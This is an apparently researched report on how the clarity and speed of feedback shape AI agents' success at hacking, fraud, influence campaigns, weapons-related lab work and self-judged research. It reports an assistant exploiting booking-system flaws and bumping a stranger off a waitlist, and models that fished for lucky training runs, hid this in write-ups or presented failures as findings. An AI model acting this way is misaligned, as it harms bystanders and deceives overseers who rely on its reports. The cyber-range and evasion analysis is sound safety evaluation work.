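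The gains seem to depend on feedback. AISI found that extra computation helped most where an agent could check its own work, for instance by running code or testing an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. Healthcare questions differ from hacking in many other ways, so the quality of the feedback may not fully explain the difference. But the pattern agrees with the earlier results on mathematics problems, where extra answers were mostly wasted without a way to recognise the right ones.

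### Zero Energy

The Last Ones was weakly defended, and AISI had deliberately left a way in. For its next test, AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a better-protected network with no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, never succeeded.

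Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this network, so its success rate there is 78% or more, with 95% confidence. At that rate, repeated runs hardly matter. The retrying happened within each run. AISI observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, running experiments and building or repairing their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its ranges before. A failed experiment still narrows down what might work, so these models were doing more than repeating independent attempts.

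Several features made the test easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. They still had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks, with no cloud systems or real users. AISI also switched off the safeguards that limit the models' help with hacking in public use.

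Other features may have made the test harder, since the models had no internet access and a smaller network offers fewer ways in. AISI treats the result as a minimum estimate of what the models can do. It plans to test the next version of the range with starting points both outside and inside the network, which should show how much the setup error mattered.

### The same feedback, with no success

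GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network as the two Astra models and got the same signs of success and failure, such as a working command or a refused login. Sol's failure therefore shows that accurate feedback isn't enough when an agent rarely or never produces an attempt that works.

Sol's failure doesn't show that its chance of success was zero. A dozen failures in a row would be compatible with a success rate as high as 22%, and AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. If its true rate was 1%, Sol would need about 300 runs to be very likely to succeed, which would cost about $50,000 at the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run. A well-funded attacker could pay that, but would do much better to use Astra, the stronger model, for $168.

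If Sol couldn't carry out some necessary step, even 300 runs would not have helped. The published results don't show whether Sol lacked an ability it needed or was just unreliable. Recording where each run stopped would help, since stopping at the same obstacle every time would point to a missing ability, while stopping in different places would point to ordinary unreliability.

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra and Sol on a much wider range of targets. Its FrontierCyber suite has 226 challenges on real, current software and hardware. Each has an objective that a program can verify, and none has a planted flaw. Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34.

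| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Challenges at every level had verifiable goals, but neither Sol nor Astra solved an Elite one. Below that level, Sol did about equally well at each predicted difficulty, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. Irregular's predictions of difficulty are therefore a poor guide to which tasks a given model can do, and an attacker might learn more by having the model try them.

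Sol's low success rates were still a concern because, as Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* points out, each solved challenge was a successful attack on a system in common use. An attacker who doesn't care which system they compromise can try many and use the attacks that work.

Irregular also ran ten longer scenarios in which a model had to plan a complete attack and recover from setbacks. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 59% of its runs on average, but it solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so an attacker who could recognise success and try again would have completed those nine.

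### An ordinary request with a clear result

An agent can exploit a security flaw even when no one asks it to. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* describes a case from August 2026 in which an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes months further ahead than the system normally allowed. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it used another flaw to remove a stranger from the list.

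The assistant could retry effectively because the booking system showed whether each attempt had secured a reservation or a higher place on the list. But this feedback covered only the man's stated goal. It didn't show that the assistant had broken a rule or that someone else had lost a place. A person might have accepted the first refusal, but an agent that measures success only by a confirmed booking treats a refusal as another failed attempt.

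### Decoys, detection and lasting access

Even a confirmed break-in can be worthless. Defenders sometimes set up decoys, which are computers or accounts that hold nothing valuable and exist to attract intruders. Getting into a decoy looks like a success, so the attacker's otherwise reliable check wrongly counts it as one. If decoys are easy to enter, a few of them can account for a large share of the apparent successes. Suppose an agent makes one attempt at each of 99 real computers, with a 1% chance of getting into each, and one attempt at a decoy it is certain to enter. On average it gets about one real success and one false one, so about half of its apparent successes are worthless. Entering the decoy may also have alerted the defenders.

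An agent can tell more easily that it has gained access than that it has been detected. A server that grants a login doesn't notify the agent when a security analyst notices the login the next morning. The agent can therefore keep treating an attempt as successful after the defenders have begun to respond, and it learns little about which of its actions exposed it. AISI's results on Zero Energy don't address detection, because nobody was watching the network.

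GPT-6 Astra succeeded on an average of 52% of the detection-evasion tasks in Irregular's evaluation and Sol on 51%, although Astra had improved or reached 100% on the other two kinds of short task. One possible explanation is that evasion offers less useful feedback to learn from, but Irregular did not test this. The whole set had only 22 challenges, so the similar scores could also come from a few tasks that are hard for both models.

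An attacker who wants to copy a file may need only a few minutes of undetected access, but one who wants to stay in a network for months risks being found every day. A successful login on the first day is no evidence about whether the attacker will still have access on the ninetieth. If defenders have a 2% chance of finding an intruder each day, the intruder has about an even chance of lasting 34 days and a 16% chance of lasting 90.

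Access can also outlast the agent that gained it. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, researchers at the policy institute RAND saw one AI model build on a different model's progress against the same target, which saved time and money. If a company only partly cleans up after an attack, a later agent may not have to start from the first step. But a thorough repair can undo every step that earlier attempts completed.

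A higher balance on a simulated chain shows that an exploit works on the copy of a contract, but someone else may empty or repair the real contract before the attacker uses it. This happened with both flaws from the sweep of 2,849 contracts. While Xiao and colleagues were arranging to rescue the funds exposed by the first flaw, an anonymous volunteer recovered them and returned them to their owners. An attacker independently found the second flaw four days after the agents did and took about $1,000. A higher balance on a real chain confirms that the money has arrived, but investigators can still trace it, and an exchange can freeze it when the thief tries to convert it into ordinary currency.

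## Which harmful aims give slow, costly or ambiguous feedback?

A group that wants to change how people vote may never learn whether it changed anyone's mind, and an intruder who wants to stay hidden for a year can't confirm that nobody has noticed. Retrying is less useful for aims like these, because the agent gets fewer attempts or can't trust the apparent results. By contrast, an attacker who runs an exploit or moves stolen funds usually finds out within seconds whether it worked.

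### What makes a success signal poor

Slow feedback limits how many attempts an agent can make in a given time. An agent that has to wait three weeks for each result before trying again can make 17 attempts in a year. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the agent has a 16% chance of succeeding at least once in that year, and it would need 17 years to make the 300 attempts required for a 95% chance. It can run attempts in parallel, but then none of them can use what the others revealed.

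Expensive tests also limit the number of attempts. A budget of $100,000 pays for 100,000 tests at $1 each, but only 20 at $5,000 each. With the same 1% success rate per attempt, 20 attempts give an 18% chance of at least one success.

A noisy test gives different results by chance, so the agent can't fully trust any single result. Suppose a test passes 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If the agent succeeds on 1% of attempts, only 8% of the attempts that pass are real successes. The share rises to 45% among attempts that pass twice and 88% among those that pass three times, so an agent can overcome noise by repeating the test. This works only if the errors are unrelated, so it doesn't help when a faulty instrument makes the same mistake every time.

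Even an accurate measurement may not show what caused the result. Suppose a party has a 50% chance of winning an election, and a covert campaign raises this to 52%. If the party wins, the chance that the campaign made the difference is 2/52, or about 4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level, the agent would need to compare about 10,000 elections where it campaigned with about 10,000 similar ones where it did nothing.

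Finally, testing can expose the agent. If each test carries a 1% risk of exposure, an agent has only a 5% chance of completing 300 tests unnoticed. If each test also has a 1% chance of succeeding and the agent stops at its first success, it has only about an even chance of succeeding before it is exposed.

### A clear signal for one stage of a long process

In legitimate biology, a step can give a clear signal when the final goal does not. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the models could design small proteins that bind, or attach, to a chosen target. Many medicines work by binding to a particular protein in the body, and a laboratory can measure binding directly.

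OpenAI's partner Onava made and tested 322 of these designs for five targets. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 35 of them, or 10.9%, bound to the intended target. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), specialised biology models supplied the proteins' sequences and selected the candidates for testing. It also cites a 19% success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model, though that figure and the 10.9% come from different experiments.

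Results varied widely between the five targets, which had 18, 8, 5, 3 and 1 successful designs. If Onava tested about the same number of designs for each target, the success rate ranged from 28% to less than 2%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one binder, a laboratory would then need to test about 10 designs for the easiest target and about 190 for the hardest. A laboratory that can test hundreds of designs could do either, so retrying works well for this step.

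But binding is only an early stage in developing a medicine. As oaoage points out, researchers must later test whether a protein binds only to its target, stays stable, has the desired biological effect and is safe. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* makes the same point about similar work with Claude, and says it will probably take years of laboratory work and clinical trials before any design becomes a treatment.

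If one binder in a hundred would eventually make a good medicine, there would be about a 70% chance that none of the 35 would. Making more designs would produce more binders, but still only 1% of them would make good medicines, and the binding test could not show which ones.

Automation can make laboratory feedback faster. In a project to lower the cost of making proteins, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. Over six rounds, GPT-5 designed batches of experiments for plates with 384 small wells, received the measurements and designed the next batch. Running many tests at once makes up for some of the delay, but only for properties that the laboratory can measure.

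### Why a laboratory result is not a weapon

Someone trying to develop a biological or chemical weapon faces a larger gap between laboratory results and the final goal. Tests can show that a sample has a certain property under controlled conditions, but the harm a weapon would do also depends on conditions outside the laboratory and on how people and health services respond.

The only full test is an attack. A failed attack could alert investigators and end the project. It would also give little guidance for another attempt, because a disappointing result could come from a mistake at almost any stage.

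Laboratory steps do give feedback along the way. The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners with them comes from a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other 76 the internet alone. The models' biological safety filters were off.

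The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials suited to a training exercise. The researchers set the goals but didn't explain how to reach them, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Participants could try each task as often as they liked.

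The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI and five without it did so, far fewer than the researchers had expected in either group. The table compares the result with the researchers' planning assumptions and with predictions from a separate survey.

| Share completing the three central tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
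|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Predicted in the survey | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes the survey of 30 forecasters with strong records of accurate prediction, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a somewhat lower chance of success) to 2.62 (a substantially higher one).

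AI seemed to help most with growing cells. The AI group had a 69% success rate, compared with 55% for the others, and succeeded about six days earlier on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. So AI may have helped people get further even though it did not help more of them finish.

### Good feedback and bad advice

The participants had much better feedback than someone working in secret would have. For the DNA task, they could send in samples every day and get exact results within 24 hours. They also started with a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to acquire materials. Even so, very few finished, which suggests that clear checks at each step and unlimited retries don't make up for a lack of skill within 156 hours of work.

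Part of the problem was that the AI models frequently gave incorrect advice, particularly about which materials and methods to use. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found these errors when they studied the participants' conversations. Participants could see when a sample had failed, but they still had to work out whether the advice or their own technique was to blame, which is hard for beginners.

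This kind of diagnosis is also difficult for AI. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks and notes that ordinary laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, which tests based on polished figures from scientific papers may leave out.

AI helps novices much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting the most out of them.

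The trial is a weak guide to what current models can do, since all the models it used are more than a year old. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models gave more accurate advice. Better advice raises the chance that each attempt succeeds, so it can help even when feedback remains slow and unclear. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) also warn against relying on inexperience for protection. (Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing rather than from written instructions.) They think basic laboratory skills are a weaker barrier than many biosecurity professionals assume.

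Slow feedback also affects the people who try to measure the danger. METR (2026) reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that four new leading models came out while it was running. The cost per participant was about $12,400, roughly ten thousand times the cost of one run in the search for flawed smart contracts. Testing whether AI helps experts develop something new would be even harder, because success is less clearly defined for new research than for an established procedure.

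### Clicks and changed minds

The operators of an influence campaign can count views, clicks and followers within minutes. But they usually want to change what people believe or how they vote, and a click is weak evidence of either. People click on things they already agree with or want to argue with, and some of the accounts that respond may be automated.

Suppose one message gets clicks from 5% of viewers and changes the minds of 0.1%, while another gets clicks from 1% and changes the minds of 0.3%. An agent that keeps whichever message gets more clicks will choose the less persuasive one. It could detect the difference in clicks with about 280 viewers per message. Detecting the difference in persuasion with an ordinary survey might require about a million respondents per message if opinion is evenly divided. Surveying the same people before and after they see the message would reduce that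 number, but the agent would still need honest answers from people who had seen it.

Recent threat reports measure success mostly by reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group that used ChatGPT to promote a supposed research institute based in Israel. The institute's website published an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI examined 36 articles that the site linked to its experts, and 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

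Typical social media posts from the campaign received few views, though its channels on the messaging app Telegram generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the lower end of the third category on the Breakout Scale, which rates how far an operation spreads across platforms and reaches real audiences. The scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind, and a campaign could reach many people without persuading any of them, or persuade only a small but important group.

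Other campaigns reached even fewer people. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network from China that tried to stir up opposition to new data centres in the United States. The campaign drew on real concerns about energy prices, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had spread meaningfully beyond the network's own activity. OpenAI also found that most posts in another campaign, which made false claims about leaks of ChatGPT users' data, received little or no visible response.

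AI doesn't seem to have helped influence operations much so far. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that the influence operations in one of its reports had generally not gained more engagement by using AI (GBH, 2025). But he also said that OpenAI had stopped, at an early stage, most of the operations it was describing. Threat reports only cover campaigns that someone has found, so they may miss the most successful ones.

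The people running a campaign may also have reasons to prefer easy measures. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert operations. Someone who has to show progress to a supervisor can always report the number of posts and followers. An AI agent with the same targets could produce more of both every month without knowing whether it was getting closer to the real goal.

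### Fraud ends in a payment

Fraud uses many of the same methods as influence operations, such as false identities and mass messages, and OpenAI (2025) covers both in the same threat report. Fraud gives clearer feedback because the fraudster wants money and can see whether the payment arrives.

This makes even very low success rates usable, such as one payment per thousand messages, and each payment also shows which message worked. A political campaign that persuades one reader in a thousand has the same success rate, but it usually can't find out who that reader was.

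Fraud can still be slow, because some fraudsters spend weeks gaining a person's trust before asking for money. The person's replies in the meantime only roughly indicate whether they will pay. A friendly reply may come from an investigator, just as a computer that is easy to enter may be a decoy. Banks can also reverse a payment after it arrives. But fraudsters eventually learn fairly clearly whether a scheme worked, and one failure rarely prevents them from approaching someone else.

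### When nobody raises the alarm

An agent trying to stay hidden gets ambiguous feedback, because it sees no response whether defenders have missed it or have noticed it but not yet acted. Defenders who have noticed it may be gathering evidence, waiting to identify everyone involved or working through a long list of warnings.

Let D be the probability that defenders have detected the agent, and v the probability that the agent would have seen some response by now if they had. If there are no false alarms, the chance that the agent is undetected, given that it has seen no response, is

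P(undetected, given no alarm) = (1 − D)/(1 − Dv)

Suppose the chance of detection, D, is 50%. If defenders respond visibly to 90% of detections, an agent that sees no response has a 91% chance of being undetected, up from 50%. If they respond visibly to only 20%, the chance rises to 56%. Used as a check, silence then has a false acceptance rate of 80%, because four out of five detected agents see no response.

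Waiting longer helps an agent learn whether it has been detected only if defenders who noticed it would eventually show themselves. If they have decided to watch quietly for six months, a hundred days without an alarm are no more informative than one. The agent could do something conspicuous to see whether anyone reacts, but that might alert defenders who hadn't noticed it.

The operators of the Russian campaign disguised their location and told ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian. OpenAI still found clues they had missed, such as an article about German politics that used the Slavic word for "traffic light" in the name of a governing coalition. OpenAI began by investigating some AI-generated social media posts, which led it to the institute. It was examining the institute's site by July 17 and published its findings on August 25. The operators could not have learned from their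 website that one of its visitors was an investigator.

Concealment is harder to confirm because investigators can search saved messages and records of computer activity months later and expose an operation through an action that nobody noticed at the time. After a year of apparent success, an agent knows only that nobody has openly acted against it. It could have been repeating the same mistake all year without finding out.

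### Plans that mix clear and unclear steps

Most large plans contain some steps that give quick, clear feedback and others that don't. A thief can confirm a transfer at once but can't be sure that investigators won't trace it. Someone running an influence campaign can confirm that a post is online, and a weapons developer can confirm some laboratory results, but neither can easily confirm the effect they want.

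Steps whose outcomes are unclear limit a plan in the same way as steps that allow only one attempt, because an agent that can't tell whether it has succeeded has no reason to retry. If a plan has two such steps, each with a 50% chance of success, it succeeds at most 25% of the time, even if the agent completes every other step. If a better model raises the chance on each unclear step to 70%, the limit rises to 49%, even though the feedback is no better.

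An agent may also be able to get clearer feedback on a step by rehearsing it. A rehearsal is more useful the more closely it matches the real task. A copy of a program behaves almost exactly like the original, while a small test audience may respond differently from a whole country. The table roughly compares the aims, and individual cases can differ considerably.

| Aim | Speed of feedback | Cost of a test | Clarity of the result | Possibility of rehearsal |
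|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits | Seconds to minutes | Usually low | High, except for decoys | Good, on a copy of the target |
| Theft of digital funds | Seconds to minutes | Usually low | High for the transfer, lower for keeping the money | Good, on a simulated blockchain |
| Fraud | Minutes to months | Low for mass messages, higher for long deceptions | High once the payment is final | Partial, because real people respond differently |
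| Influence | Minutes for clicks, weeks or longer for beliefs | Low for clicks, high for beliefs | High for clicks, low for beliefs | Partial, on small audiences |
| Weapons development | Often days or weeks for laboratory steps, only after use for the final effect | High | Often good for single steps, poor for the final effect | Limited to some steps |
| Concealment | Months or years, and sometimes never | Low for waiting, but active tests risk exposure | Low, because silence has several explanations | Partial, against known detection tools but not human investigators |

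## Can an agent judge its own success when the world does not tell it?

When an agent can't get a quick, clear result from the world, it can check its work by rereading it, asking another model to judge it, taking a vote, writing tests, running a simulation or looking for a formal proof. These checks usually take minutes instead of weeks, so the agent can go back to making hundreds of attempts. But none of them measures the real outcome, and all of them can pass work that fails in practice.

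### Six substitutes for a missing signal

Suppose an agent writes a program to calculate a company's payroll tax, and the tax office won't report any mistakes for a year. In the meantime, the agent could check the program in six ways.

| Substitute | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | Whether the agent finds a fault when it rereads the code | Faults that the agent doesn't recognise as faults |
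| Another model as judge | Whether a second model finds a fault | Faults that both models overlook |
| Vote | Whether several separately written programs give the same tax bill | A mistake that most of the programs share |
| Tests the agent writes | Whether the program gives the expected tax for a few sample employees | Cases the agent didn't think of, and wrong expected amounts |
| Simulation | Whether the program copes with an invented year of pay records | Anything the invented year leaves out, such as an employee who moves abroad |
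| Formal proof | Whether the program follows a precisely stated rule for every possible input | A mistake in the stated rule |

If the agent has misread the rule on overtime pay, the program could pass all six. The agent sees nothing wrong when it rereads the code, and a second model may misread the rule the same way. The agent's tests check for the wrong amount, and the formal proof shows that the program follows the rule as the agent misread it. To catch the mistake, the agent needs information that doesn't depend on its reading of the rule, such as a past tax return that the office accepted.

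Reliable information of this kind can greatly reduce the number of checks needed. In *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, Lu (2026) tested a simple search method, without a language model, that repaired small logical programs. Whenever a program failed, the check returned an input that the program got wrong, along with the right output. The method then skipped every later candidate that got the same input wrong. On the largest group of tasks, it needed about 10 calls to the check on average, compared with 1,094 when it simply tried the candidates in order. Both approaches eventually solved every task. The method still had to sort through the candidates itself, so it saved only calls to the check.

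This method is safe only if the returned output is right. If an agent writes its own test and gets the expected output wrong, the same filter rejects every correct program.

### Why more judges may not help

Asking an unreliable judge several times, or asking several judges, and taking a majority vote works well against random errors. Suppose the judgements are independent, and each passes a right answer at least two-thirds of the time and a wrong answer at most one-third of the time. Lu shows that a majority of N judgements is then wrong with a probability of at most e^(−N/18), so 83 judgements are enough to bring the error rate below 1%.

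But repeating a check removes random error only if the check already separates right from wrong. If a particular wrong answer passes 60% of the time, a majority vote of 101 independent judgements passes it about 98% of the time. Lu also points out that judges with correlated errors don't meet the conditions, and that repeated agreement is no evidence that a judge is sound.

In practice, judges share errors. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight language models on answers to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Of 11,015 wrong answers, a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. On average, a judge accepted about 51% of wrong answers. If every wrong answer had been equally convincing and the judges' errors had been independent, only about 15% would have been accepted by six or more.

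Suppose that 95% of judges accept each correct answer. Some wrong answers are deceptive, and 80% of judges accept them. The rest are obviously wrong, and only 20% of judges accept them. A large panel that decides by vote passes nearly all the deceptive answers and almost none of the obvious ones. If 30% of the wrong answers are deceptive, the panel passes about 30% of wrong answers, which is better than a single judge's 38%. If 60% are deceptive, it passes about 60%, which is worse than a single judge's 56%.

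The panel also passes more correct answers, so a higher false acceptance rate doesn't settle whether voting hurts. Let t₁ and f₁ be the true and false acceptance rates of one judgement, and t_k and f_k those of a majority of k. Iyengar proves that voting lowers the precision ceiling, the highest success rate that retrying can reach with the check, exactly when

f_k/f₁ > t_k/t₁

Voting hurts when it increases wrong acceptances by a larger factor than right ones. In the example with 60% deceptive answers, wrong acceptances rise by 7% (from 56% to 60%) and right ones by 5% (from 95% to 100%), so the ceiling falls slightly.

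Iyengar compared one judgement with the majority vote of nine judgements, each from a judge picked at random. The second set of questions, GPQA, covers difficult science.

| Effect of nine judgements instead of one | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | Up 5% | Down 25% |
| Correct answers accepted | Up 3% | Up 7% |
| Precision ceiling | Fell on 61% of problems | Rose on 86% of problems |
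| Success rate | Changed by −0.3 to +0.1 points | Rose by up to 4.8 points |

The extra judgements barely helped on the mathematics problems but clearly helped on the science questions. Even there, when a judgement used as much of a fixed budget as a new answer, asking for nine every time did 3.8 points worse than the best mix of answers and judgements.

The best kind of judge also varied with the task. Weaver, a system that combines several weak checks into one score, picked a right answer for 86% to 93% of the mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On the science questions it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judgement. An agent therefore can't safely assume that a check that works on one kind of task will work on another. To find out, it needs some tasks with known answers, which it doesn't have for many open-ended aims.

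### Judges that agree only with themselves

Open-ended work may have no agreed answer to check a judge against. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two models each reviewed the same five research papers, all written by AI agents, twice. On a ten-point scale, Gemini 4 Argon's two scores for the same paper differed by 0.4 points on average, and Muse Wonder's by 0.6. But Gemini's average score was 5.4 and Muse's was 4.1. For one paper, Gemini recommended minor revision, while Muse recommended major revision or rejection.

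An agent that asked only Gemini, even ten times, would get a steady score and might mistake that for accuracy. It would not see the 1.3-point gap between the two reviewers. Both models, however, rated the papers' correctness higher than their novelty or clarity, so their reviews may be more useful for finding weak points than for deciding whether a paper is good enough.

Reviews from inside a project can be more generous. A third model, which reviewed first drafts while the agents were working, gave every paper five out of five for how easily a reader could verify its claims, while Gemini gave 4.3 and Muse 2.8. Leniency doesn't fully explain the gap, because the third model could also see the research records and so had better grounds for confidence.

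*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) describes a much larger comparison, in which 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Model judges agreed only weakly with the scientists. Giving the judges relevant literature or telling them to take the role of a scientist helped very little.

Training on human ratings helped much more. After such training, Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model, beat the leading models by up to 27% and agreed with the scientists about as well as human peer reviewers agree with one another. So a model can learn to judge open-ended work, though this one learned from a large set of human ratings. It also learned the scientists' preferences. They favoured ideas that resembled their own and valued likely truth over novelty, so a judge that matches them may undervalue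 an unusual idea that turns out to be right.

### How agents judge their own research

Some of the clearest evidence on self-judgement comes from AI research, where agents must decide which ideas to pursue and when a result is good enough. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a new way of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

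Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that one would score well by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how original the methods were.

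Here the agents did have a success signal, but it was noisy. Picking the best of many noisy scores makes a useless method look good. If chance gives the scores a standard deviation of one point, the best of 10 runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average, and the best of 100 about 2.5 points too high. An agent can correct for this by running the chosen version again and counting only the new score. The models' notes show that they understood the problem, so an inability to judge doesn't fully explain the inflated results. Owen and Bye do not settle how much of the inflation came from deliberate cheating and how much from confusion.

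Agents can also mistake their own failures for discoveries. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from Epoch AI's daily work and graded them by the standards Epoch applies to employees. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output length limit for other models too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models' abilities. Checking one of the empty runs might have revealed the cause.

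In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none of six models met the employee standard. On research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

That preference would make self-review a weak check. Suppose 20% of an agent's drafts are good enough, and its self-review passes 95% of those and 70% of the rest. Only about 25% of the drafts that pass would be good enough, so an agent that writes drafts until one passes would do only slightly better than one that always uses its first draft.

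### When self-review is right and the agent still fails

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a different problem. They took the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers and gave it to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect changes in the data reaching a certain kind of model. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, and extra computing for experiments. The papers' original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

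The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated weak negative results as important findings.

Over dozens of rounds of revision, the agents' self-review never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviews raised many of the same problems that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours, never fundamentally changed their approach, and stopped with more than half of their model budget left.

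An agent can correctly recognise that its work has failed but not know what to do next, and keep making attempts that are too alike. Rewording a paper doesn't fix a badly designed experiment, so the chance of success stays near zero however many rewordings the agent tries.

The results don't show that the self-review was a good check, though. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right every time. Kirgis and colleagues could measure how often the self-review accepts good papers by testing it on some, such as those the human authors had written on the same questions.

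Two papers are too few to show how often agents would fail on other questions. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. But the scores were very low, and nearly all the same problems appeared when one experiment was repeated with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software.

### What tests and reviewers miss

Software has better automatic checks than research, but these checks cover only part of what people want. In 2025, METR compared automatic tests with human review for code that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written for open-source projects. The code passed the tests in 38% of attempts, but the reviewers found none of it ready to use without changes. Common problems included missing documentation, too few new tests and poor code quality. An agent that stopped when the tests passed would have submitted unfinished work.

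The model is now old, and newer ones may write tidier code, but the comparison still shows that a success rate measured with tests can be far from the rate by the user's standard. An agent can narrow the gap by adding checks for formatting or documentation, which are easy to automate, but judging whether other programmers can maintain the code in five years is harder to automate.

Human review is also an imperfect standard. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a new committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

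Human reviewers are also vulnerable to retrying. If reviewers accept 10% of poor papers, a developer who submits 22 poor papers has a 90% chance of getting at least one accepted. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, the developer can then report only the acceptance.

### Is the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. If they are right, rapid progress on automatically scored tests is weak evidence of progress on work that requires judgement. Agents improve quickly where they can try something, measure the result and try again, but they can't choose a good research question that way. Kapoor and colleagues cite the rejected papers as evidence, but all three also worked on that study,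 so it isn't independent support for their view.

A second interpretation is that the boundary between tasks with a success signal and tasks without one keeps moving, because agents increasingly build checks where none existed. For example, agents can write mathematical proofs in Lean, which lets a program check whether a long argument is sound, a job that once took experts weeks of reading.

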